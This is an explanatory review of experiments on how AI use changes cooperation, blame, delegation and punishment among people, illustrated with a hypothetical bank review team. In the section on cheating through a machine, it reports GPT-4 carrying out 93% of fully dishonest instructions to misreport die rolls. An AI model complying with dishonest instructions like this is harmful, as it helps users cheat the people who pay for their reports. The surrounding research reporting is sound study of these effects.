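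Nobody gains by free riding when the rest of the group contributes fully, so the difficulty is trusting the others to do so. A player choosing between 20 hours and none should put in 20 only if the chance that all three others will too is at least 62.5%. If the others decide independently, each must be about 85% likely to put in 20, so a small doubt about each colleague is enough to make contributing nothing the sensible choice.

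In this game, players put in 10.4 hours when others might use AI and 12.62 when nobody could, a fall of about 18% (21% by the paper's method). Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that AI would help, because a person who consulted a chatbot would presumably learn that full effort pays best for everybody, and the others could count on that. This result is not independent of the public goods result, because the same people had played that game just before and may have carried their attitude over.

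The players' uncertainty was reasonable, because a chatbot's advice to a colleague depended on which chatbot the colleague asked. The researchers put the two games to chatbots 100 times each. In the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and the full 20 tokens 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended zero hours 81 times, while Gemini recommended all 20 hours 95 times.

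### Why they gave less

The players also filled in the same kind of table as the students in Zurich. Among those told that others might use AI, 80% were conditional cooperators and 13% were free riders, similar to the 73% and 12% in the group where nobody could use it. But players who thought AI might be involved responded somewhat less to what others gave. For every 10 extra tokens from the others, they added about 1.4 fewer tokens than players in the other group.

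The data only partly support the explanation that people gave less because they expected less from others, as conditional cooperation would predict. In the public goods game, expected contributions fell only from 7.79 tokens to 7.28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. What players thought the others would consider an appropriate contribution fell more clearly, from 8.64 tokens to 6.61, so they seem to have felt less obliged to contribute. In the weakest-link game, by contrast, players expected less effort from others (9.41 hours instead of 11.38) and also thought less effort was appropriate themselves.

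Players also felt less close to the others when group members might use AI, with an average closeness of about 5 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 6.2 when members could not use it. However, the question was slightly different in the AI condition. It asked players specifically about members who were allowed to use AI, and singling those members out may itself have made them seem more distant. Atella-Suri and Kube collected all of these answers after the players had made their choices, so some players may have adjusted their stated beliefs to justify those choices.

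Nobody in this comparison saw any AI advice or learned whether another player had used it, so the experiment measures the effect of suspicion alone. At the bank, a reviewer might cut back because of a rumour that a colleague uses a chatbot, even if the rumour is false.

### When ChatGPT decides for the partner

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied people delegating decisions to AI rather than taking its advice. They had 2,905 people play five two-player games in which ChatGPT could take over one player's decision. Both players received the money, so a selfish choice against the AI still left a real person with less.

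In some versions of the experiment, the other player knew whether ChatGPT or a human had decided and could respond differently to each. In another, players with AI support could delegate in secret, so the other player had to make a single choice without knowing whether ChatGPT or a human had decided. The ChatGPT model, which made its choices in advance, dates from early 2023 and is much less capable than today's models.

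People treated the AI's decisions worse than human ones in all five games.

| | Partner's decision made by a human | Partner's decision made by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Chose the most popular of five planets to match the partner | 69% | 60% |
| Offered the partner, out of 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |

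In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The stag hunt is closer to the weakest-link game, since each player earns the most by cooperating if the other cooperates too. The last row comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses.

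When players did not know whether ChatGPT had decided, they behaved much as they did towards humans, even though most said afterwards that they expected others to delegate. Players delegated 38% of decisions when delegation was visible and 41% when it was secret. In a separate test, 647 other people tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones, and in four of the five games they did no better than guessing.

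The difference between known and unknown AI use may partly come from how the researchers asked for answers. When AI use was visible, each player gave two answers, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT. Asking for both together may lead people to make them different. Players in the secret version gave only one answer, so they had nothing to contrast it with. It would be a cleaner comparison to ask one group only about a human and another only about the AI.

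Worse treatment did not always lower average earnings, because ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators received 5 units each and two defectors 3 each, while a lone defector received 8 and left the cooperator with 1. Two humans who each cooperate 56% of the time earn about 4.4 each on average. If ChatGPT plays for one of them and always cooperates, while the other cooperates 49% of the time, the pair's average rises to about 4.7. But the player represented by ChatGPT gets only about 3.0 and the partner gets 6.5, so people who delegate to an accommodating AI may earn less as a result.

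This also explains why an earlier version of the study sounds more pessimistic. The preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), reported a 6% loss in expected payoffs. It calculated this by matching the choices people made towards ChatGPT with each other, which measures the human reaction well but leaves out ChatGPT's own generosity. The published version counts ChatGPT's actual moves and finds that average payoffs rose in several games, though they fell in the planet game, where ChatGPT rarely picked the most popular answer.

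### Experiments that found no fall in cooperation

In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) gave one player in a pair a chatbot to consult and told both players who had it. The player with the chatbot still made the decision. The 484 people in the final sample played either the prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to rely on a second player, who can then share the gains or keep everything. Access to the chatbot made no statistically significant difference to cooperation in either game.

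Players without AI treated their partners almost the same whether or not the partner had a chatbot. In the prisoner's dilemma, 34% of them cooperated with a partner who had one, compared with 36% of players in the same position when neither player had one. Among players who had the chatbot, 28% cooperated, compared with 48% in the control group. With about 50 pairs in each condition, this 20-point gap fell just short of statistical significance. The data are consistent with anything from almost no change to a drop of nearly 40 points, so they do not show that AI advice is harmless.

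Shen and colleagues also report that players without AI saw partners who had it as less warm and more competitive. The evidence is weaker for warmth than for competition. In the trust game, when the partner had AI, investors rated their partners' warmth 0.18 points lower than the partners rated theirs, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap was the same when nobody had AI. It probably reflects the game itself, because an investor can lose everything to a selfish partner and has good reason to find that partner cold. In the prisoner's dilemma, players facing an AI-assisted partner gave higher ratings for competition (0.69) than the assisted partners did (0.56), although the ratings did not differ significantly between pairs with and without AI.

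*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports a stronger null result. In the study, 236 people played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three humans and one computer program. The program gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was a human. After each round, players saw the group's total contribution but not each player's contribution.

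The researchers had expected people to contribute less alongside an AI, but they found no significant difference. A further test, which they had not planned in advance, indicated that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens out of 100, a limit narrow enough to be informative. Nearly a fifth of the players said they had doubted the description of the group, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. People's contributions depended mainly on what the group had given in the round before and on their own earlier contributions.

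The small effect of the program's strategy is harder to explain. A program that gives everything adds 100 tokens to the total in every round, so people who follow the group should have given more with it than with a program that gave nothing. The study had only about 13 groups for each combination of label and strategy, so it may have missed moderate differences.

Other research has found that an agent's strategy matters in one-to-one interactions. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which people exploited cooperative machines more readily than equally cooperative humans. ChatGPT cooperated constantly, which left it open to the same exploitation. An agent that responds to its partner is more likely to sustain cooperation. Atella-Suri and Kube cite a study by Crandall and colleagues (2018) in which machines sustained cooperation with people in repeated games when they had suitable ways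 to signal. They also cite Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), who found that bots could get more cooperation from people than other humans did in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but lost this advantage once people knew they were bots.

### Why the results differ

The main experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Role of the AI | What players knew | Rounds | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
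| Shirado and colleagues | Steered for both drivers | Both cars had it | 10 | Turn-taking disappeared |
| Atella-Suri and Kube | Might advise others | Others might use it, they could not | 1 per game | Fell |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Decided for the partner | Either who had decided, or only that it might be ChatGPT | 1 per decision | Fell only when they knew |
| Shen and colleagues | Advised one player | Who had it | 1 | No significant change |
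| Mutzner and colleagues | Was said to be a group member | One member was an AI, but only totals were visible | 10 | No effect above 5 tokens in 100 |

Sample size explains some of the disagreement. Dvorak and colleagues found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 7 percentage points, with almost 2,000 people who each made a choice in both conditions. Shen and colleagues put different people in each condition and had about 50 pairs. This design would need roughly 800 people per condition to detect a fall of that size reliably. Their result for the players without AI is therefore compatible with the larger study.

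The fall of 2.14 tokens out of 20 in Atella-Suri and Kube's study is nearly 11% of what players had to give. That is about twice the largest effect consistent with Mutzner and colleagues' ten-round study, so sample size does not explain the conflict between them. Feedback is one plausible reason. People who play once have only their suspicions to act on, but people who see the group's total after every round can respond to that instead. Mutzner and colleagues favour a related explanation, that totals hide who gave what and so leave people with no grounds to blame the AI in particular. They suggest repeating the experiment with individual contributions visible. If cooperation then fell in the groups with an AI, it would mean that hiding individual contributions had kept cooperation up.

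Unequal access may matter too. Atella-Suri and Kube barred their players from using a tool that others might have, which could feel unfair or make the others seem like a different team. In the secret version of the ChatGPT experiment, every player had a turn when they could delegate, and uncertainty about the partner did no harm. The comparison is only suggestive, because one experiment concerned advice and the other delegation. If unequal access matters, a manager could avoid some of the harm by giving every reviewer the same tools. An experiment could test this by telling one group that everyone may use AI and another that no one may, then comparing their contributions.

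The same two studies have conflicting implications for whether colleagues should disclose their use of AI. Uncertainty lowered contributions in the Bonn study, which suggests that they should, but people in the ChatGPT experiment behaved worse when they knew about the AI use. The answer probably depends on how the colleague used AI. Learning that she used a chatbot to look up a rule might be reassuring, but learning that it made her decision might not.

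Automatic steering differs from all these cases because it removed the need to cooperate. The drivers did not have to distrust each other or dislike AI to stop taking turns. A team could also stop cooperating while its members stayed on good terms.

### From strangers to colleagues

Nearly all of these players were strangers who would never meet. In the games they played only once, they could not build a reputation, return a favour or find out that they had misjudged somebody. Such games work well for isolating what people assume about AI users before dealing with any. The players' situation is most like that of a new team, or of an established team in the week after a new tool arrives.

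First impressions can have lasting effects if people are conditional cooperators. Suppose two groups start at the Bonn averages of 9.53 and 7.39 tokens, and everyone then gives four-fifths of what the others gave in the previous round. By the fifth round, contributions fall to 3.9 and 3.0 tokens. The group that began with suspicions is still 22% behind, even if nobody in it used AI.

Experience could also correct the first impression. Dvorak and colleagues note that their players might have learned over repeated games that ChatGPT was more cooperative than they had assumed. But in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, people played with the bots repeatedly, and the bots still lost their advantage when people knew they were bots. A player who learns that an AI always cooperates may also exploit it.

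Colleagues can also talk, which most of these players could not. When manual drivers could send two stock messages, turn-taking rose from 5.3% to 24.7% of rounds. Colleagues can say much more than "Go ahead"; for example, they can agree on what AI is for or ask whether somebody has read a file. But being able to talk is not enough, because drivers with automatic steering had the same messages and seldom used them.

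It matters a great deal what the members of an oversight team can see of each other's effort. In this respect, the bank's reviewers are more like the players in Bonn, who had only their guesses to go on, than the groups that saw only totals, where the AI label made no difference. Those totals measured exactly how much people had contributed, which a count of closed cases does not. A reviewer who suspects that her colleagues are letting a chatbot do their checking cannot tell from the figures on the manager's screen whether she is right.

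## Experiments on who is held responsible

Suppose the bank's AI recommends refunding a fraudster, a reviewer approves the refund, and her colleagues find out a month later. She may feel less responsible than if she had decided alone. Her colleagues may think the mistake was mostly hers or mostly the software's. They may also act on that opinion, for example by complaining to the manager or refusing to help her next time, or they may do nothing. Her feelings, their opinions and their actions need not agree, and researchers have measured each in a different way.

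### Cheating through a machine

If delegating to a machine makes people feel less responsible, they should cheat more when the machine does the cheating. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the first, 597 people each watched ten die rolls in private and earned 1 to 6 cents per roll, depending on the number reported. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time would earn 60.

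One group reported their own rolls. The others had to let a machine report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote rules for what the machine should report for each number on the die. Some chose training examples from an honest player, an occasional cheat or a player who always reported six. The rest set a goal on a seven-position dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

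| How people reported the rolls | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving a machine rules | about 75% |
| By choosing examples to train it on | about 50% |
| By setting a goal | 12 to 16% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of instruction they had to give, and they were about as honest as the people who had been forced to delegate.

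The results fit Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan's argument that a vague goal spares people from asking how the machine will reach it. People who cheat by writing rules must state that a one should become a six, while those using the dial only have to turn it towards profit, so they can cheat more easily without feeling dishonest. The dial also had five in-between positions, which gave people more ways to cheat a little, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

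Vagueness probably doesn't fully explain the cheating. People cheated more with rules, which left nothing vague, than when they reported the rolls themselves. The researchers had not expected this. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words and could be as vague as they liked. By the writers' own account, only about a quarter of the instructions asked for any cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. A ready-made "maximize profit" setting may tempt people to cheat more than having to write their own instructions does.

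Human and machine delegates differed in how often they obeyed. GPT-4 carried out 93% of the fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task, while people who could earn a bonus for obeying carried out 42%, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its figure may not apply to current ones, but the human figure shows that people often don't follow dishonest instructions even with a bonus on offer. A junior colleague may well refuse if a reviewer tells them to approve forty files unread, but the reviewer needs nobody's agreement if she can get the same result by moving a software setting from accuracy towards speed.

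These experiments measured what people did, not how responsible they felt. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan said that participants were aware of their moral responsibility and that delegating made this responsibility easier to ignore.

### How responsible people feel

In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) asked people directly about responsibility. Their 399 participants in Jena, Germany, played a game about dividing money. In one version, a single decider chose between a fair split (€10 each for the decider and a recipient) and a selfish one (€12 for the decider and €2 for the recipient). In another, two people decided together, and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. In a third, a computer chose for one of the two deciders, who still received the money. The computer chose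 the selfish option as often as earlier human players had, and the participants knew this.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people who decided alone felt 14 points more responsible for the outcome than people who decided with another human, and about 16 points more than people who decided with a computer. The difference of about 2 points between those with a human partner and those with a computer could easily be due to chance, so a computer seems to reduce a person's sense of responsibility about as much as a human partner does. Guilt and the number of selfish choices did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

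The one exception was that people felt 19 points more responsible for their partner's earnings when the computer chose on the partner's behalf, which makes sense because the partner then had no say. The abstract of an earlier version, Strobel and Kirchkamp's *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2017), reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility. The 2018 paper measures responsibility separately for the outcome and for each player's earnings, and finds no significant difference between human and machine partners for the outcome.

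People may get more relief from a machine they choose to involve. Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to divide with a recipient and let them bring in ChatGPT, which then carried out the transfer. Around 35% did so, although this made the experiment much longer, and they gave the recipient significantly less. A comparison group could use an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps, so the researchers could separate the effect of an AI that seems able to take responsibility from the effect of merely having an intermediary.

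Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did might have been stingier to begin with. That explanation is less plausible because people who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve it. People who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to involve it.

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) removed the selfish motive by having participants choose between two donations that didn't affect their own pay. One donation paid for a mosquito net for one child, and the other paid for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The two experiments had 5,639 participants in total. In the first, which mostly involved students, 17% handed the decision to an AI when they could, and 6.75% handed it to another person. In larger German and American samples, the corresponding figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

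In the second experiment, people who delegated rated their responsibility about three-quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale, and the difference was about a quarter of a point larger when the delegate was an AI. This is only a correlation, and people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. In the first experiment, however, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. With a human delegate, 4% gave the first reason and 44% the second.

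Hüholt and Szech suspect that some people persuaded themselves to trust the AI. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate to a human, ratings of AI did not differ between the two versions. The difference is small, but it is hard to explain with participants' existing opinions of AI because they did not know which version they would get.

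### How observers divide responsibility

The most relevant evidence for the bank comes from Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. They ran four vignette experiments, in which people judge written scenarios that differ in one randomly varied detail. The 1,801 participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, but not who caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more to the employee. In some scenarios they imagined being that employee.

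| Mistake, and who the participant judged | Employee paired with AI | Employee paired with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending, oneself | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified client records, another person | 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers, another person | 65 | 54 |
| Loans too large to repay, oneself | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending, another person | 64 | 55 |
| Discriminatory lending, oneself (repeated) | 56 | 45 |

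The employee paired with an AI received 7 to 13 more points than the one paired with a human. (The paper's overview gives the largest gap as 14, but 13 fits its detailed results.) The gap appeared even when people judged themselves, though they usually have a motive to blame somebody else. The type of mistake, falsified records or a filing error, also made little difference.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy, meaning how much freedom to act each team member seems to have. Participants rated the employee's autonomy at about 71 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI and about 53 when the teammate was human. Differences in perceived autonomy could account for about 44% of the shift in responsibility. People seem to think of the AI as working within limits that others set, and so see the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden it. Neither how much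 of a mind people thought the AI had nor how threatened they felt by AI at work explained the shift.

The evidence is weaker for this explanation than for the shift itself. The researchers asked participants about the AI's autonomy instead of varying it. They asked after participants had assigned responsibility, so some people may have given answers that justified their earlier ones. They also did not preregister the studies by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

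The slider poses a bigger problem, because it measures shares. Suppose an observer would blame the employee 6 out of 10 whoever she worked with. The slider would go to 50 if a human colleague also deserved 6, but to 67 if an AI deserved only 3. The employee's share would rise by 17 points even though the observer blamed her no more. This could explain why Kirchkamp and Strobel, who had people rate their own responsibility on a separate scale, found no increase with a machine partner. The smallest gap in the loan studies came from the first one, whose slider ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible" and did not name the partner. Asking people to rate each team member separately would show whether blame for the human increases.

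Even in the higher figures, participants assigned about a third of the responsibility to the AI. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) also found that people saw AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, though they regarded the assistants as tools. Observers therefore do not seem to see a complete responsibility gap. The shift of responsibility towards the human resembles a moral crumple zone, but the loan scenarios did not specify how much control the employee had, so they cannot show whether people blame her for things she could not have prevented.

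### Whether it was acceptable to use AI

Observers may also object more to the decision itself when it comes from an AI. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied this in two preregistered experiments with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. Participants rated how socially appropriate various choices were and earned a bonus for giving the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what people in general think.

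In the first experiment, one person divided £10 with another, either directly or by delegating the decision to a language model. Participants rated 8 of the 11 possible splits as less appropriate when they came from the model, including the equal split, which was still rated most appropriate in both cases. The differences were small. The largest was about 0.21, on a scale where neighbouring answers such as "somewhat" and "very" inappropriate were 0.67 apart.

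The second experiment used the ultimatum game, so the other person could refuse the offer at a cost to both. Participants found refusing a low offer no more acceptable when a model had made it. Disapproving of a stingy AI decision therefore did not make them more willing to see its user lose money. But they found it more acceptable to refuse overly generous offers from a model, perhaps because these were unfair to the person it represented. They did not object to a model refusing an offer on someone's behalf.

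People may not act on such norms. In an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, players demanded more money when ChatGPT made the offer.

### Whether observers make the person pay

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, let people pay or fine someone who had delegated a task. Their 149 participants at a German university each solved ten picture puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. For some the delegate was another person, and for others it was an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room. The other participant received the bonus only if the answer to one randomly chosen puzzle was correct.

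The people who stood to receive the bonus could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to €4. They stated an amount for each possible case before learning what had happened. These are the average amounts, all of which were rewards.

| | After a correct answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Used own work, could have delegated to a person | €2.03 | €0.73 |
| Delegated to a person | €2.09 | €0.83 |
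| Used own work, could have delegated to a machine | €2.38 | €0.85 |
| Delegated to a machine | €2.70 | €1.30 |

After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to a machine received 44 cents more than those who had relied on their own work (p = 0.041). Those who had delegated to a person received only 10 cents more, a difference that was not statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

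The data support this only weakly. The paper doesn't report a direct test comparing the two kinds of delegate. After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to a machine received 47 cents more than people who had delegated to a person, but a rough calculation from the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that gap. After a correct answer, people who had delegated to the machine also received 32 cents more than people who had used their own work, so participants may simply have liked the decision to use the machine, whatever the outcome.

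In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, by contrast, people who handed an unfair decision to another person avoided most of the punishment. The delegate had chosen to be unfair and could be punished for it. In the puzzle experiment, the human delegates had only made a mistake, and participants could change only the decider's pay. People did not seem to expect an advantage from using a machine either, since 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to a person, a difference that could be due to chance. They were more likely to delegate if they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

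Other evidence suggests that people can be treated worse for delegating to a machine than to a human. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making*, a 2026 study of lending games, found that borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision, and less likely still when the delegate was an algorithm. They attributed this to the lender's lack of effort and involvement. Kirchkamp and Strobel also cite an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2016), in which observers rewarded people more for delegating to a human than to a computer, regardless of the outcome.

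These results may be consistent with each other if observers care about why somebody delegated. A person who is bad at puzzles may be helping the other participant by using a machine, while a lender who leaves the decision to an algorithm may seem unwilling to make the effort.

People who take advice still make the decision themselves. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) had people pay to punish others who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice. How much they punished depended on what the advice recommended, not on whether it came from an AI or a human. They did, however, assign some of the blame to AI advisers.

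### Choice, cause and money

Observers might hold people more responsible for using AI when they chose to use it than when they had to. In the die-roll experiments, people cheated about equally in both cases, but those experiments had no observers. The loan scenarios assigned the employee a partner, while the puzzle and lending experiments let people choose whether to delegate. None of them compared how observers treat people who chose to use AI and people whose employers required it.

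Blame also depends on whether observers know who caused the harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, a set of scenario studies from 2026, one party told another to make money, and the second decided to do it by hacking into banks. Participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, human or AI. Participants in the loan scenarios were not told of any such act, and may have relied instead on the general idea that humans are in charge. The shift of blame towards the human may therefore shrink or reverse when records show that the AI introduced the error.

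Finally, moving a slider has no consequences. Hüholt and Szech tested how much real consequences affect the choice to delegate. When the donation was real instead of hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. The gap between the two was 13.8 percentage points with a real donation, compared with 5.2 with a hypothetical one. Real consequences could also affect blame, though this experiment did not test that.

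The people we blame for harm can also differ from the people we think should pay for it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm that a machine caused, but expected the developers to pay more. The study itself compares how jurors assign fault when they can assign some to the AI and when they cannot. At the bank, colleagues could not record that the software was at fault if the complaint form listed only employees.

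### The reviewer who approved the refund

The AI at the bank recommended a refund, and the reviewer approved it. She didn't choose to work with AI or delegate the decision to it, so her case is closer to taking advice than to the puzzle experiment, where nobody checked the machine's answers. If the advice experiment is a good guide, her colleagues will punish her about as much as if a human colleague had recommended the refund, without the leniency that Feier and colleagues found.

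She will probably feel less responsible than if she had handled the case alone, much as she would if she had shared it with a colleague. If her colleagues know only that the team and its AI made a mistake, the loan scenarios suggest that they will give her somewhat more than half of the responsibility. They will have a specific act to blame her for if the log shows that she approved the refund after four seconds, and a reason to blame the AI if it shows that the AI left out the page that revealed the fraud.

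Blame also depends on why a team member relied on the AI. Colleagues may forgive her if she lacked the expertise to judge the case, but not if she used the AI to avoid reading the file, and they often cannot tell which reason she had.

None of the participants in these experiments had the job of catching a machine's mistakes. Observers might judge the reviewer more harshly because her job was to stop exactly this kind of refund, or more leniently if they know that she had twenty seconds per case and that the AI is almost always right. The experiments also didn't test how several human checkers would divide the blame among themselves. If a second reviewer had also approved the refund, each could blame the other as well as the AI. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, a single partner, human or machine, was enough to make people feel less responsible.

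## Experiments on accusing and punishing rule breakers

Suppose one of the bank's three reviewers falsely tells her colleagues that she read a file before approving it. For the team to enforce its norm, someone has to notice what she did, someone has to accuse her, and someone has to punish her in some way. She then has to make amends if the three are to keep working together. Researchers have studied how AI affects each of these steps, mostly one step at a time and among strangers.

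### Noticing and accusing

Most people are bad at spotting lies, and a false accusation hurts the accuser as well as the accused, so people tend not to accuse others of lying. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) examines whether software changes this. The researchers asked 986 people to write about their weekend plans, once truthfully and once falsely, and trained an algorithm on 1,536 of these statements. It classified 67% of them correctly, catching 81% of the lies but flagging 47% of the true statements.

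Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each. They knew that half the statements were lies. A correct judgement earned them £0.50, and an accusation put the writer's bonus at risk. One group judged without help, one saw the algorithm's verdict automatically, and one could buy the verdict for £0.05. A fourth group could also ask to buy it, but the researchers withheld it and refunded the money.

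The counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

| | Judges who accused | Liars accused, out of 255 | Honest writers accused, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19% | 40 | 58 |
| Verdict for sale | 32% | 83 | 79 |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 30% | 94 | 61 |

Without AI help, people rarely accused anyone, and when they did they were wrong more often than right. Showing everyone the AI's verdict more than doubled the number of liars caught and added hardly any false accusations. Offering the verdict for sale led to about as many accusations. More of them were against honest people, but chance could explain that difference.

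Only 31% of people bought the verdict when they could. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of the buyers made the accusation, compared with 40% of the people who saw the same verdict without asking for it. The buyers do not seem to have been already much more inclined to accuse. In the fourth group, people who asked for a verdict but never got it accused 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who did not ask, a difference that was not statistically significant.

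Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people who bought the algorithm's verdict may have passed accountability for the accusation to the algorithm. Their data give this only limited support. People who expected to feel guilty about a false accusation were no more likely to buy the verdict, but people who thought the algorithm was better than the average human were more likely to buy it. Confidence in the algorithm alone could explain most of the result.

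A flag would be much less reliable in an office than in this experiment, because most colleagues tell the truth. If 1 in 20 claims by reviewers were false, an algorithm with the same error rates would be right about only 8% of the people it flagged. Colleagues who followed it as faithfully as the buyers did would mostly accuse innocent people. However, the judges in the experiment would never meet the writers, who could not reply. A reviewer who has to keep working with the accused would probably be more hesitant to accuse them, even after a flag.

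Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2023) report in *Algorithmic Leviathan or Individual Choice* that when people get unreliable information about what others did, their reluctance to punish in person can lead them to prefer automatic enforcement by a rule.

### A human or a computer as the punisher

In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) let rule breakers choose whether a human judge or a computer would punish them. In each group of five, four members had 200 points each and earned half a point for every point that any of them put into a common project. The fifth served as judge and contributed nothing. The rule was to contribute all 200 points, and anyone who gave less had to take a penalty. In the two versions that published a table of penalties, a member who gave 100 points gained 50 by holding back but lost at least 95 to the penalty, so members did not gain by breaking the rule.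 The game lasted 20 rounds, with new groups each round.

In one version, the judge and the computer had to apply the same penalty table. In another, there were two tables. The lighter one took 95 points from somebody who had contributed 100, and the harsher one took 150. The computer picked between them at random, while the judge could choose. In the third version, players did not know the size of the penalty in advance.

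Rule breakers preferred the computer to a human judge when they had broken the rule badly and were unsure how severe the penalty would be. They may have expected an indignant judge to choose the harsher penalty table, whereas the computer gave them an even chance of the lighter one. Human judges were generally reluctant to let the computer punish, but less so when they had no say in the size of the penalty. Players rated human and computer penalties as about equally fair, except that they thought a light penalty fairer when a judge had chosen it than when the computer had drawn it at random.

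This suggests that the bank's reviewers would accept automatic penalties for small, clearly defined breaches, such as approving a file without opening it. But they would lose the goodwill that arises when a colleague could have been harsh and chose not to be. Every rule breaker in this game had to be punished, and the judge had no stake in the project, so the experiment cannot show whether people harmed by a colleague's shirking would bother to do anything about it.

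Outsiders are less neutral between humans and machines than these players were. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 people evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. They thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than decisions by a human. Even minimal human review of the algorithm's recommendation closed this gap, except among Black liberals, for whom it only narrowed. An employer could therefore make automated penalties look fair by adding a manager's signature, even if the manager had checked nothing.

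### Sanctions when the partners seem to be machines

If a bank adds an AI to a team of three human reviewers, the humans may feel less need to do their share. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, tested whether sanctions prevent this. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Every player was human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. This separated the effect of that belief from any effect of how real machines play.

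| What players could do after each round | How much less they gave when they took their partners for machines (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 tokens |
| Also reward others at a cost | 2.2 to 5.9 tokens |
| Also punish others at a cost | 1.0 to 4.2 tokens |
| Also do either | −1.5 to 2.3 tokens |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, whether players thought they were playing with people or machines, but the gap between the two cases remained. When both rewards and punishments were available, the gap was no longer detectable. Players seldom punished, using about 2% of their opportunities against people and 4% against supposed machines, so punishment must have worked mainly as a threat. Rewards were common, but less so for supposed machines. When players could only reward, they used 47%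 of their opportunities with supposed machines and 73% with people.

Makovi and colleagues found a possible reason in how players responded to rewards. Those who thought their partners were machines often gave less after receiving two or three rewards, as if testing whether the rewards would keep coming. This pattern disappeared when the others could also punish them. The researchers noticed it only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. It is also unclear whether adding rewards to punishment closes the gap better than punishment alone, because the two intervals overlap. A rough comparison from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.08.

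When the researchers told players that only one or two of their partners were machines, contributions were no different from those in groups that everyone believed to be human. This side finding, the most relevant result for the bank, fits Mutzner and colleagues' finding that one AI member made no detectable difference. It suggests that a human team with a single AI in the queue may not need special sanctions.

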